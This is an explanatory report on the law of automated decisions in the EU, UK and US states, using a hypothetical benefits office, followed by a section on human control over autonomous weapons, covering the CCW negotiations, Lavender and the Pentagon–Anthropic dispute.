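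The court didn't define "strongly" with a percentage, but it noted the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. If officials in the 90-second office uphold 980 of the 1,000 recommended refusals, the situation looks similar. Although the ruling concerned two companies, its reasoning fits an official who relies on a score from the office's own software. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that officials simply follow the score, since careful officials might also agree with most of the recommendations. The redesigned office requires officials to record their own decision before they see the score, and that record is much better evidence of independent judgment than a signature.

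### The Uber fine

In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions about drivers. This is the largest fine so far for automated decision-making. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, describes it as the second-largest fine ever under the GDPR, after Meta's 1.2 billion euros.

The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the complaint because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

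Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently, according to the Dutch data protection authority. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, explains that these counted as automated decisions because no human took part, and that they affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver can't earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

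Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Stanciuc, Uber says the suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent one. If the decision stands, even a short automated suspension can break the law. That matters for any benefits office whose software stops payments during an investigation, because recipients have to live without the money in the meantime.

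### The UK's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts these decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health information. Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

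The UK has largely replaced a ban on solely automated decisions with four safeguards. An organisation may make most such decisions if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond to it, provides human intervention and lets them contest the result. The audit office, which sends refusals without anyone reviewing them first, would need an authorising law in the EU. In the UK, data protection law would let it operate with these four safeguards, as long as it avoided sensitive data or met the stricter conditions for using it.

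The UK regulator's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), explains when human involvement is meaningful. The reviewer must understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. Each decision must be reviewed this way before it takes effect. Neither designing the system nor making occasional spot checks counts. All 1,000 refusals from the audit office would therefore be solely automated, including the 100 that auditors later re-examine.

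The draft also contains a possible loophole, because a system doesn't count as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The council might argue that its published formula is such a rule. This would be convincing for a condition such as living in the city, but the score uses income and missing documents to judge whether someone probably qualifies. The draft's example of a solely automated decision is a system that evaluates people's entitlement to a benefit by profiling them.

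This guidance was not yet final in late 2026. The ICO's consultation (2026) closed on 29 May. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to the government announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

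### What the organisation has to explain

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but preambles aren't binding.

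In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit too weak. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get this result from their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The court linked this right to the right to contest a decision, since people can't challenge reasons they don't understand.

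The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The ruling doesn't specify which counterfactual an organisation must give when several are true, so the benefits office might comply by mentioning the 76 euros of income but not the tenancy agreement.

Companies often refuse to explain a score because they consider the method a trade secret. The court gave neither side automatic priority. A company that objects must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. This process is slow for the person, who has to start a case to get the information, but the company no longer makes the final decision. The benefits office should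 make sure its contract lets it pass the contractor's weights to a regulator or a court.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that can apply even if a human made the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most types of AI system that the Act lists as high-risk. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If an official refused the applicant with 63 points, the explanation would have to cover the official's reasons as well as the score.

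It is unclear how much the human must have relied on the AI. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, while the preamble refers more narrowly to decisions "mainly" based on it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly describes the right as covering decisions "primarily" based on high-risk systems. On the narrow reading, an official who gave the score some weight but relied mostly on bank statements might not have to provide this explanation. The wider reading fits the article's purpose better, because applicants can't know how much the score mattered until someone tells them.

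### What oversight the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It divides these duties between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. In the benefits office, the contractor is the provider and the office is the deployer.

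| Article | Who must act | Main duties | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the output understandable to deployers and supply instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and oversight | The contractor explains that the formula ignores rent, debts and illness, and how often it is wrong |
| 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out | Enable people to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject it and stop the system | Officials can open the whole file, depart from the recommendation and halt the refusals |
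| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent and trained overseers with authority and support, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people that it helps make decisions about them | The manager gives officials enough time, and the letters mention the software |

None of these articles generally requires a human to decide each case. The main exception is remote identification, for instance by face, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The audit office could therefore satisfy the AI Act's oversight requirements and still violate Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody is involved in the individual refusals.

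The Act also doesn't specify how many errors the overseers must catch or how much time they need for each case. An office could meet every training requirement while its officials catch only 5 of the 200 wrongful refusals, so it still needs to test how well its reviews catch errors.

### Whether the formula counts as AI

These duties apply only if the benefits formula legally counts as an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems based on rules defined solely by humans. If a committee chose the 15 points, the formula is probably not an AI system. If a learning procedure found them, it might be, although the Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of simple statistical methods such as linear regression.

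This distinction makes little sense to the applicant, since the same 63 points lead to the same letter either way. The averaging rule in Australia's Robodebt scheme was also written by people. An office that uses such a rule may still have duties under the GDPR, which covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

Providers can also argue that a system on the high-risk list isn't really high-risk, for example because it only prepares a file for a human. That exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people by automatically evaluating things such as their economic situation. The benefits formula does this, so its contractor probably couldn't use the exception. Providers who use the exception must still register the system in a public EU database, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticises the May 2026 amendment for reducing the information they must enter. With less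 information, campaigners and researchers will find it harder to notice a doubtful classification.

### When the duties begin

The amendment moves most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One main reason was that the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the European standards bodies fell behind with the technical standards. Regulators will presume that a provider who follows these standards complies with the corresponding parts of the Act.

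Disability and digital rights groups objected to the delay. The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* also criticises the amendment for weakening the AI literacy requirements, which concern how well staff understand the systems they use. Article 26 still requires training for those who oversee high-risk systems, but only once that article applies. Public authorities may have even longer for systems they already used, since the Act as originally adopted gave them until August 2030 to make those systems comply.

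It is uncertain when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. An unsigned guide, Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, gives the date as 2 August 2026, but the right depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed those rules. Until a court decides, neither an applicant nor an office can be sure whether the right applies. The office can avoid the problem by explaining its refusals now, which is easy with this formula.

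### California and Colorado

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, and the states differ in how they treat human involvement in automated decisions. California's privacy regulator has issued rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must tell people about the technology before using it, explain its role on request and, with several exceptions, let them opt out. One exception lets a business offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out.

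The Californian rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the UK's idea of meaningful involvement, but meeting it has a greater consequence in one respect, because a job applicant in California who gets a human reviewer loses the right to advance notice about the technology and the right to opt out. The rules also don't cover government offices.

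Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, so a company can't avoid it just by having a person make the final choice. After an adverse decision, the company must explain the technology's role, and the person affected can ask to have wrong data corrected and the decision reconsidered by a human. The law is more useful than California's approach to someone refused by a bank on the basis of a score, because banks usually have an employee somewhere in the process.

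### When a human is involved just enough

LOTI points out that, under data protection law, human review determines whether a decision is solely automated and is also one of the safeguards people can demand if it is. An organisation may therefore avoid having to offer these safeguards, including review on request, by building some human review into the process from the beginning.

| Law | If no person is meaningfully involved | If a person decides with the help of the output |
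|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Prohibited unless an exception applies; explanation on request | Article 22 doesn't apply, unless the person draws strongly on the output |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest | None of these specific safeguards |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Notice and explanation | Notice and explanation, though how much reliance Article 86 requires is disputed |
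| California, businesses | Advance notice, explanation and a qualified right to opt out | None of these, if the person's involvement meets the standard |
| Colorado, companies | Explanation, correction and reconsideration | The same, if the technology materially influenced the decision |

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* sets out two lawful options for UK employers. They can admit that a process is solely automated and provide the safeguards, or make the human involvement real. Either is acceptable in principle, but an organisation may choose the cheaper one even when it serves people worse.

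Suppose the benefits office is in the UK and has fully automated its refusals. It warns all 1,000 applicants, 300 reply, and a reviewer spends 300 hours on their cases and corrects 110 wrongful refusals. The manager then stops the warnings and has officials review every file for five minutes before refusal, taking 83 hours a year. If this review is thorough enough to meet the legal test, the safeguards in data protection law would no longer apply to any of the applicants. If officials also correct only 20 mistakes, the office would save 217 hours, but 90 more people would be wrongly refused benefits.

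Five minutes may be too short for a meaningful review, but the legal test mostly concerns what the reviewer knows and is able to do, and an official could meet it while missing most of the errors. Courts and regulators could fix much of this problem by examining how reviews turn out. Legislators could fix it more simply by giving everyone notice and a chance to reply whenever software substantially influences a serious decision, whether or not an official takes part.

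### The duty to inquire

British public law may already protect some of the people in this gap. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, bases an argument on a 1976 case about grammar schools. (This is not the Huq who defends a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to abandon it, but did not find out whether it could select pupils satisfactorily without the teachers.

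The court found that order unlawful. Lord Diplock wrote that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences an official decision, those steps should include asking whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out depends on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the system. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they are.

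If the benefits office's manager bought the formula without asking how often it was wrong, the office has refused 1,000 people without knowing that one refusal in five was a mistake. The error rate seems central to whether officials can reasonably rely on the recommendation, so a court might accept the argument and find the refusals unlawful even though an official signed every one.

But applicants would struggle to win. As Samiul Huq explains, what to investigate is mainly the authority's decision, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig therefore doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the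 more important information about that system becomes to a rational decision.

Courts also have reason to expect more inquiry here than in an ordinary case. They hesitate to demand investigations that would overwhelm an authority, but one investigation of a formula covers everyone it affects. The office would need 50 hours to review 150 sampled files at 20 minutes each, and would learn a great deal about all 1,000 refusals.

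Even so, the duty to inquire can't replace the safeguards for automated decisions. It binds public authorities but not banks or private employers. Applicants must usually go to court within three months, and even a successful challenge may only require the authority to decide again. An authority that studies its error rate and changes nothing has still made its inquiries, so the applicant would need a different legal argument. Applicants who don't know that software was involved also have no reason to ask whether anyone checked it.

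### What the UK parliamentary committee proposed

That last problem is a main concern of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report published on 14 September by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee found that people often don't know AI is affecting them. It also found that the law lets developers pass too much liability to the organisations that use their systems, which may be less able to find the risks. In the benefits office, the city would be responsible for a formula that only the contractor fully understands.

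*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement in automated decisions. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply a product of the system's output.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the committee's 20 recommendations in detail. The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a regulator that can take systems off the market, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI systems with significant effects on people and explain fully what they use them for. As Rijo reports it, this duty depends on the system's effects, not on whether a human made the final decision. It would therefore cover the applicant who now gets a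 refusal from an official and never learns about the score.

These are only recommendations. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments. Until Parliament acts, a UK office has to tell people about its software only if some other law requires it; otherwise, doing so is voluntary.

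### The benefits office under EU law

Suppose the redesigned benefits office is in an EU country. The software pays the 9,000 applicants who score below 60, and officials decide the other 1,000 cases themselves.

The refusals are probably not solely automated, since officials have the facts, the time and the authority to decide for themselves. The payments are harder to justify legally because Article 22 also covers favourable decisions. The office therefore needs a law that authorises automated approvals, even though hardly anyone will complain about them. Without one, officials would have to consider all 9,000 payments. Even two minutes each would take 300 hours, nearly as long as the careful review of the refusals, and the reviews might still be too superficial to count as human involvement. The office should ask for the authorising law instead.

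Selecting a file for review could itself be a decision. If applicants who score below 60 get their money the same afternoon and the others wait eight weeks, the score has a serious effect on someone who owes rent, whatever the official decides later. The *SCHUFA* ruling and the Uber decision both strengthen this argument. A short deadline for reviews, or a provisional payment when the deadline passes, would reduce the harm and the legal risk.

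If an official refuses an application, the applicant may not be able to use Article 15(1)(h), because the decision isn't solely automated. But the ordinary right of access still covers the personal data the office holds, including the score of 63 and the entry "no scan found". National administrative law also usually requires an authority to give reasons for a refusal. A letter that states the recorded facts, the official's reasons and the role of the score would meet these duties and largely meet Article 86.

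If a learning procedure produced the formula and the formula counts as AI, the office must prepare for December 2027. Public bodies that deploy such a system have to appoint and train overseers, assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, and register their use of it. If the council changes the 15 points, the office may also take on the provider's duties, because these pass to a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system. The contract should therefore provide for changes to the weights and make the contractor responsible for testing them.

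The applicant may not need any of these rules to win. If the law entitles people who have lost their papers in a fire to hardship payments, the refusal is unlawful even if an official reviewed the case carefully and explained the decision fully. A court can overturn the refusal by reading the benefits law and the applicant's evidence, without learning how the formula works.

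## Keeping human control over the use of weapons

Control over a weapon has to work before the weapon strikes, because nobody can reverse a mistaken killing the way a court can overturn an office's refusal to pay. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about how to achieve such control.

### How the phrase reached the United Nations

In 2013 the British government promised that its weapons would always operate under human control. The campaign group Article 36 objected in *Killer Robots* that the government hadn't explained what such control involved. It could range from choosing every target to merely switching the weapon on, so the group added the word "meaningful" to demand a minimum level of control.

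Later that year, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Several delegations took up Article 36's phrase when the talks began in 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has met since 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

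### Control at each stage of an attack

Suppose an army uses a drone that searches for tanks and attacks them. People can exercise control at five stages:

| Stage | What a person can decide | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | What the software recognises as a tank | The battlefield differs from the test site |
| Authorisation | Whether to launch, where, and for how long | Civilians enter the area after the launch |
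| Target selection | Whether this object is a lawful target | The sensor image is misleading |
| Engagement | Whether to strike now, given who is nearby | Someone walks into range before impact |
| Abort | Whether to call off the attack | The order arrives too late or not at all |

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets in place of a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that the weapon's users probably won't know who or what it will strike.

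In 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law always requires direct human control over these two stages or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The laws of war prohibit attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. That judgment may change if a tank moves from an empty field to a hospital car park, which is a strong reason for deciding late. But a commander who knows that an area contains only tanks can make the judgment for the whole area before launch. In September 2026 Turkey sided with allowing earlier control, saying that control doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript.

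Armies want autonomous drones partly because jamming cuts the link to the operator. The same jamming would block an order to abort, so an abort button is a limited safeguard. The experts' December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), therefore accepts weapons that deactivate or destroy themselves as an alternative to weapons that people can switch off in time.

### Limits that replace a decision on each strike

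The December draft also lists limits that a commander can set in advance: the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A simplified calculation shows how they reduce the risk:

expected mistaken strikes = r × A × T × p

Here r is the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre per hour, A is the area in square kilometres, T is the duration in hours, and p is the probability that the software mistakes such a vehicle for a tank and attacks it.

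Suppose r is 0.2 and p is 3%. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour will encounter one civilian vehicle on average, so the expected number of mistaken strikes is 0.03. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours will, on average, encounter 200 civilian vehicles and mistakenly attack six. A limit of two engagements would cap mistaken strikes at two, but it wouldn't make either strike more accurate.

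The calculation is only as accurate as the commander's estimates. If a road closes and refugees cross the fields instead, r may rise to many times the assumed value. A short mission leaves less time for such changes. These limits are therefore a much more convincing substitute for individual decisions at sea or in an empty desert than in a city.

Restricting the type of target mainly reduces p. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These remain military objectives over time, whereas other objects are lawful targets only because of how someone uses them. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time a weapon finds it.

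### What the Red Cross and governments want

The ICRC wants a treaty that combines this restriction with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces or armed groups could acquire them. But it doesn't propose banning every weapon that selects its own targets.

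Many states and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also want binding rules. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humans must always remain in control and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Russia said there that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose the form that control takes and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. Both statements come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

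The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks don't need this approval.

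American officials argue that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon, and that automation can help a weapon hit what its commander intended. That is plausible for a missile interceptor. But requiring "appropriate" human judgment sets no minimum, and the department that wants a weapon also decides what is appropriate for it. Judgment also doesn't guarantee control, because a commander may think carefully before launching a drone and then be unable to recall it.

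The directive may soon change. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update its policy within 90 days. The new version had not appeared by late September.

### The negotiations in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument", which could become the basis for a treaty or for voluntary rules. Its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system covers any combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without a human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that armies increasingly connect many sensors, computers and weapons in one network, and that different parts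 may find, check and strike each target. Under this definition, it may be impossible to say in advance which parts belong to the weapon.

The final text was weaker than the July draft, which, according to the ICRC, had required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Yu relays a Washington Post report in which anonymous sources said that American and Russian diplomats led the removal of several clauses in the last 15 hours of talks. The deleted wording had required weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner and people to review AI-selected targets before an attack. The US and Russian foreign ministries did not answer the newspaper's questions.

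In den Bosch nevertheless called the result "monumental". He said the report still requires control and human judgment, and provides for people to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Human Rights Watch was more critical in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but also considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that an earlier draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states took that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

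The conference still did not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the proposed text at about two in the morning on 21 November would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

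The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. A binding protocol remains possible, but any state can block it at the end.

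Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States would not have to consent to such a treaty, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Many supporters of a treaty would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made few mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued from 2013 onwards that a machine that kills people violates their dignity because it treats them as targets to process. It can't understand the value of a life, and its victims can't appeal to anyone's humanity. An ICRC expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objects that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor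 and machine operations".

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even enemies in war must relate to each other as persons. A soldier who shoots an enemy can still recognise them as someone with a life of their own, but a machine has no such attitude.

The main objection is that this argument also applies to some killing by human soldiers. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates never sees the people it kills, and a soldier at close range may kill out of hatred. Amanda Sharkey, who supports limits on autonomous weapons, concluded in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone, because people understand it in too many ways.

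Defenders can reply that somebody at least considered the people at those coordinates before ordering the artillery to fire. But a commander who sends a drone against a particular tank formation may have considered its crews just as carefully, so the reply does not rule out every autonomous weapon. It is strongest against weapons that search for individual people matching a profile, because nobody has considered the person the weapon finds.

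A harder problem for human control is that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might obey the laws of war better because they don't act out of fear or revenge. Suppose soldiers would mistakenly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 60. Someone who insists on soldiers for the sake of dignity has to justify 40 more deaths. They might answer that no army can establish such figures before it fights. That is a good reply today, but it would no longer hold if the evidence improved enough.

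### When people approve a machine's targets

Much military AI only suggests targets, which a person then approves. These systems probably fall outside the experts' definition because a human intervenes, even if very briefly.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, they said, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army had tested a sample of several hundred people and found the system right about 90% of the time.

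The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions of international law.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Some people were wrongly marked because they used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a recorded voice is a woman's, but not to find out who owns a phone now. An outsider can't settle the dispute without records of how long analysts took, what they looked at and how often they rejected a suggestion.

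American forces have worked at a similar scale. According to Yu, the Washington Post reported that they used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. That is one every 86 seconds, close to the pace of the 90-second office. But if ten teams worked in parallel, each would have had more than 14 minutes per target, so the total isn't enough to judge how careful the review was. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision about what to strike, but that doesn't establish how much they knew when they decided.

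### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military work.

The two sides disagreed less about weapons than this suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be important for defence. A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither autonomous weapons without human involvement nor mass surveillance. But the department insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes, and the main dispute was over who should set the limits.

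In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

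Each side could say it was defending human control. Commanders can't fully control a weapon if its supplier can change how the software behaves during a war. But a supplier that sets no limits on use can't stop the military from using a model for tasks it is known to fail at. The government can also argue that it is democratically accountable, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Still, "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit where the law sets few rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Congress could set firmer limits that neither side could change alone.

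Human control doesn't resolve the objection to mass surveillance, however. Even if an official personally approved every search of Americans' data, the people under surveillance would be no freer.

### Why the target gets no explanation

The benefits office warns applicants before it refuses them and tells them why. An army usually can't do this for the soldiers it attacks, because they would move or shoot first, and those it kills can't contest the decision afterwards. The laws of war also allow attacks on enemy soldiers because they are soldiers, whatever they have done individually, so an explanation wouldn't help them get the decision changed.

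Other people still need explanations. Operators have to know what a weapon will treat as a target, and investigators have to find out why it struck the wrong target. The December 2025 draft called for understandable controls and for internal investigations of incidents that may have broken the law. Families and the public may learn from these investigations if governments publish the findings.

Control and explanation are therefore separate conditions, and when one is missing, the other matters more. A benefits applicant can point out that they sent the missing document, but nobody could ask the man with the second-hand phone, who could have cleared up the error in one sentence. Whoever approves an attack has to find out, without the target's help, everything the target could have told them. They need more time and better evidence than a benefits official does, but the Israeli officers described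 having far less time and much weaker evidence.

People in a war have a few ways to influence what happens to them. Unless circumstances don't permit it, the law requires armies to give civilians effective warning of attacks that may affect them, so that they can leave. Soldiers can surrender, after which it is illegal to attack them. But a raised white flag protects a soldier only if the person or machine about to fire can recognise it and stop.
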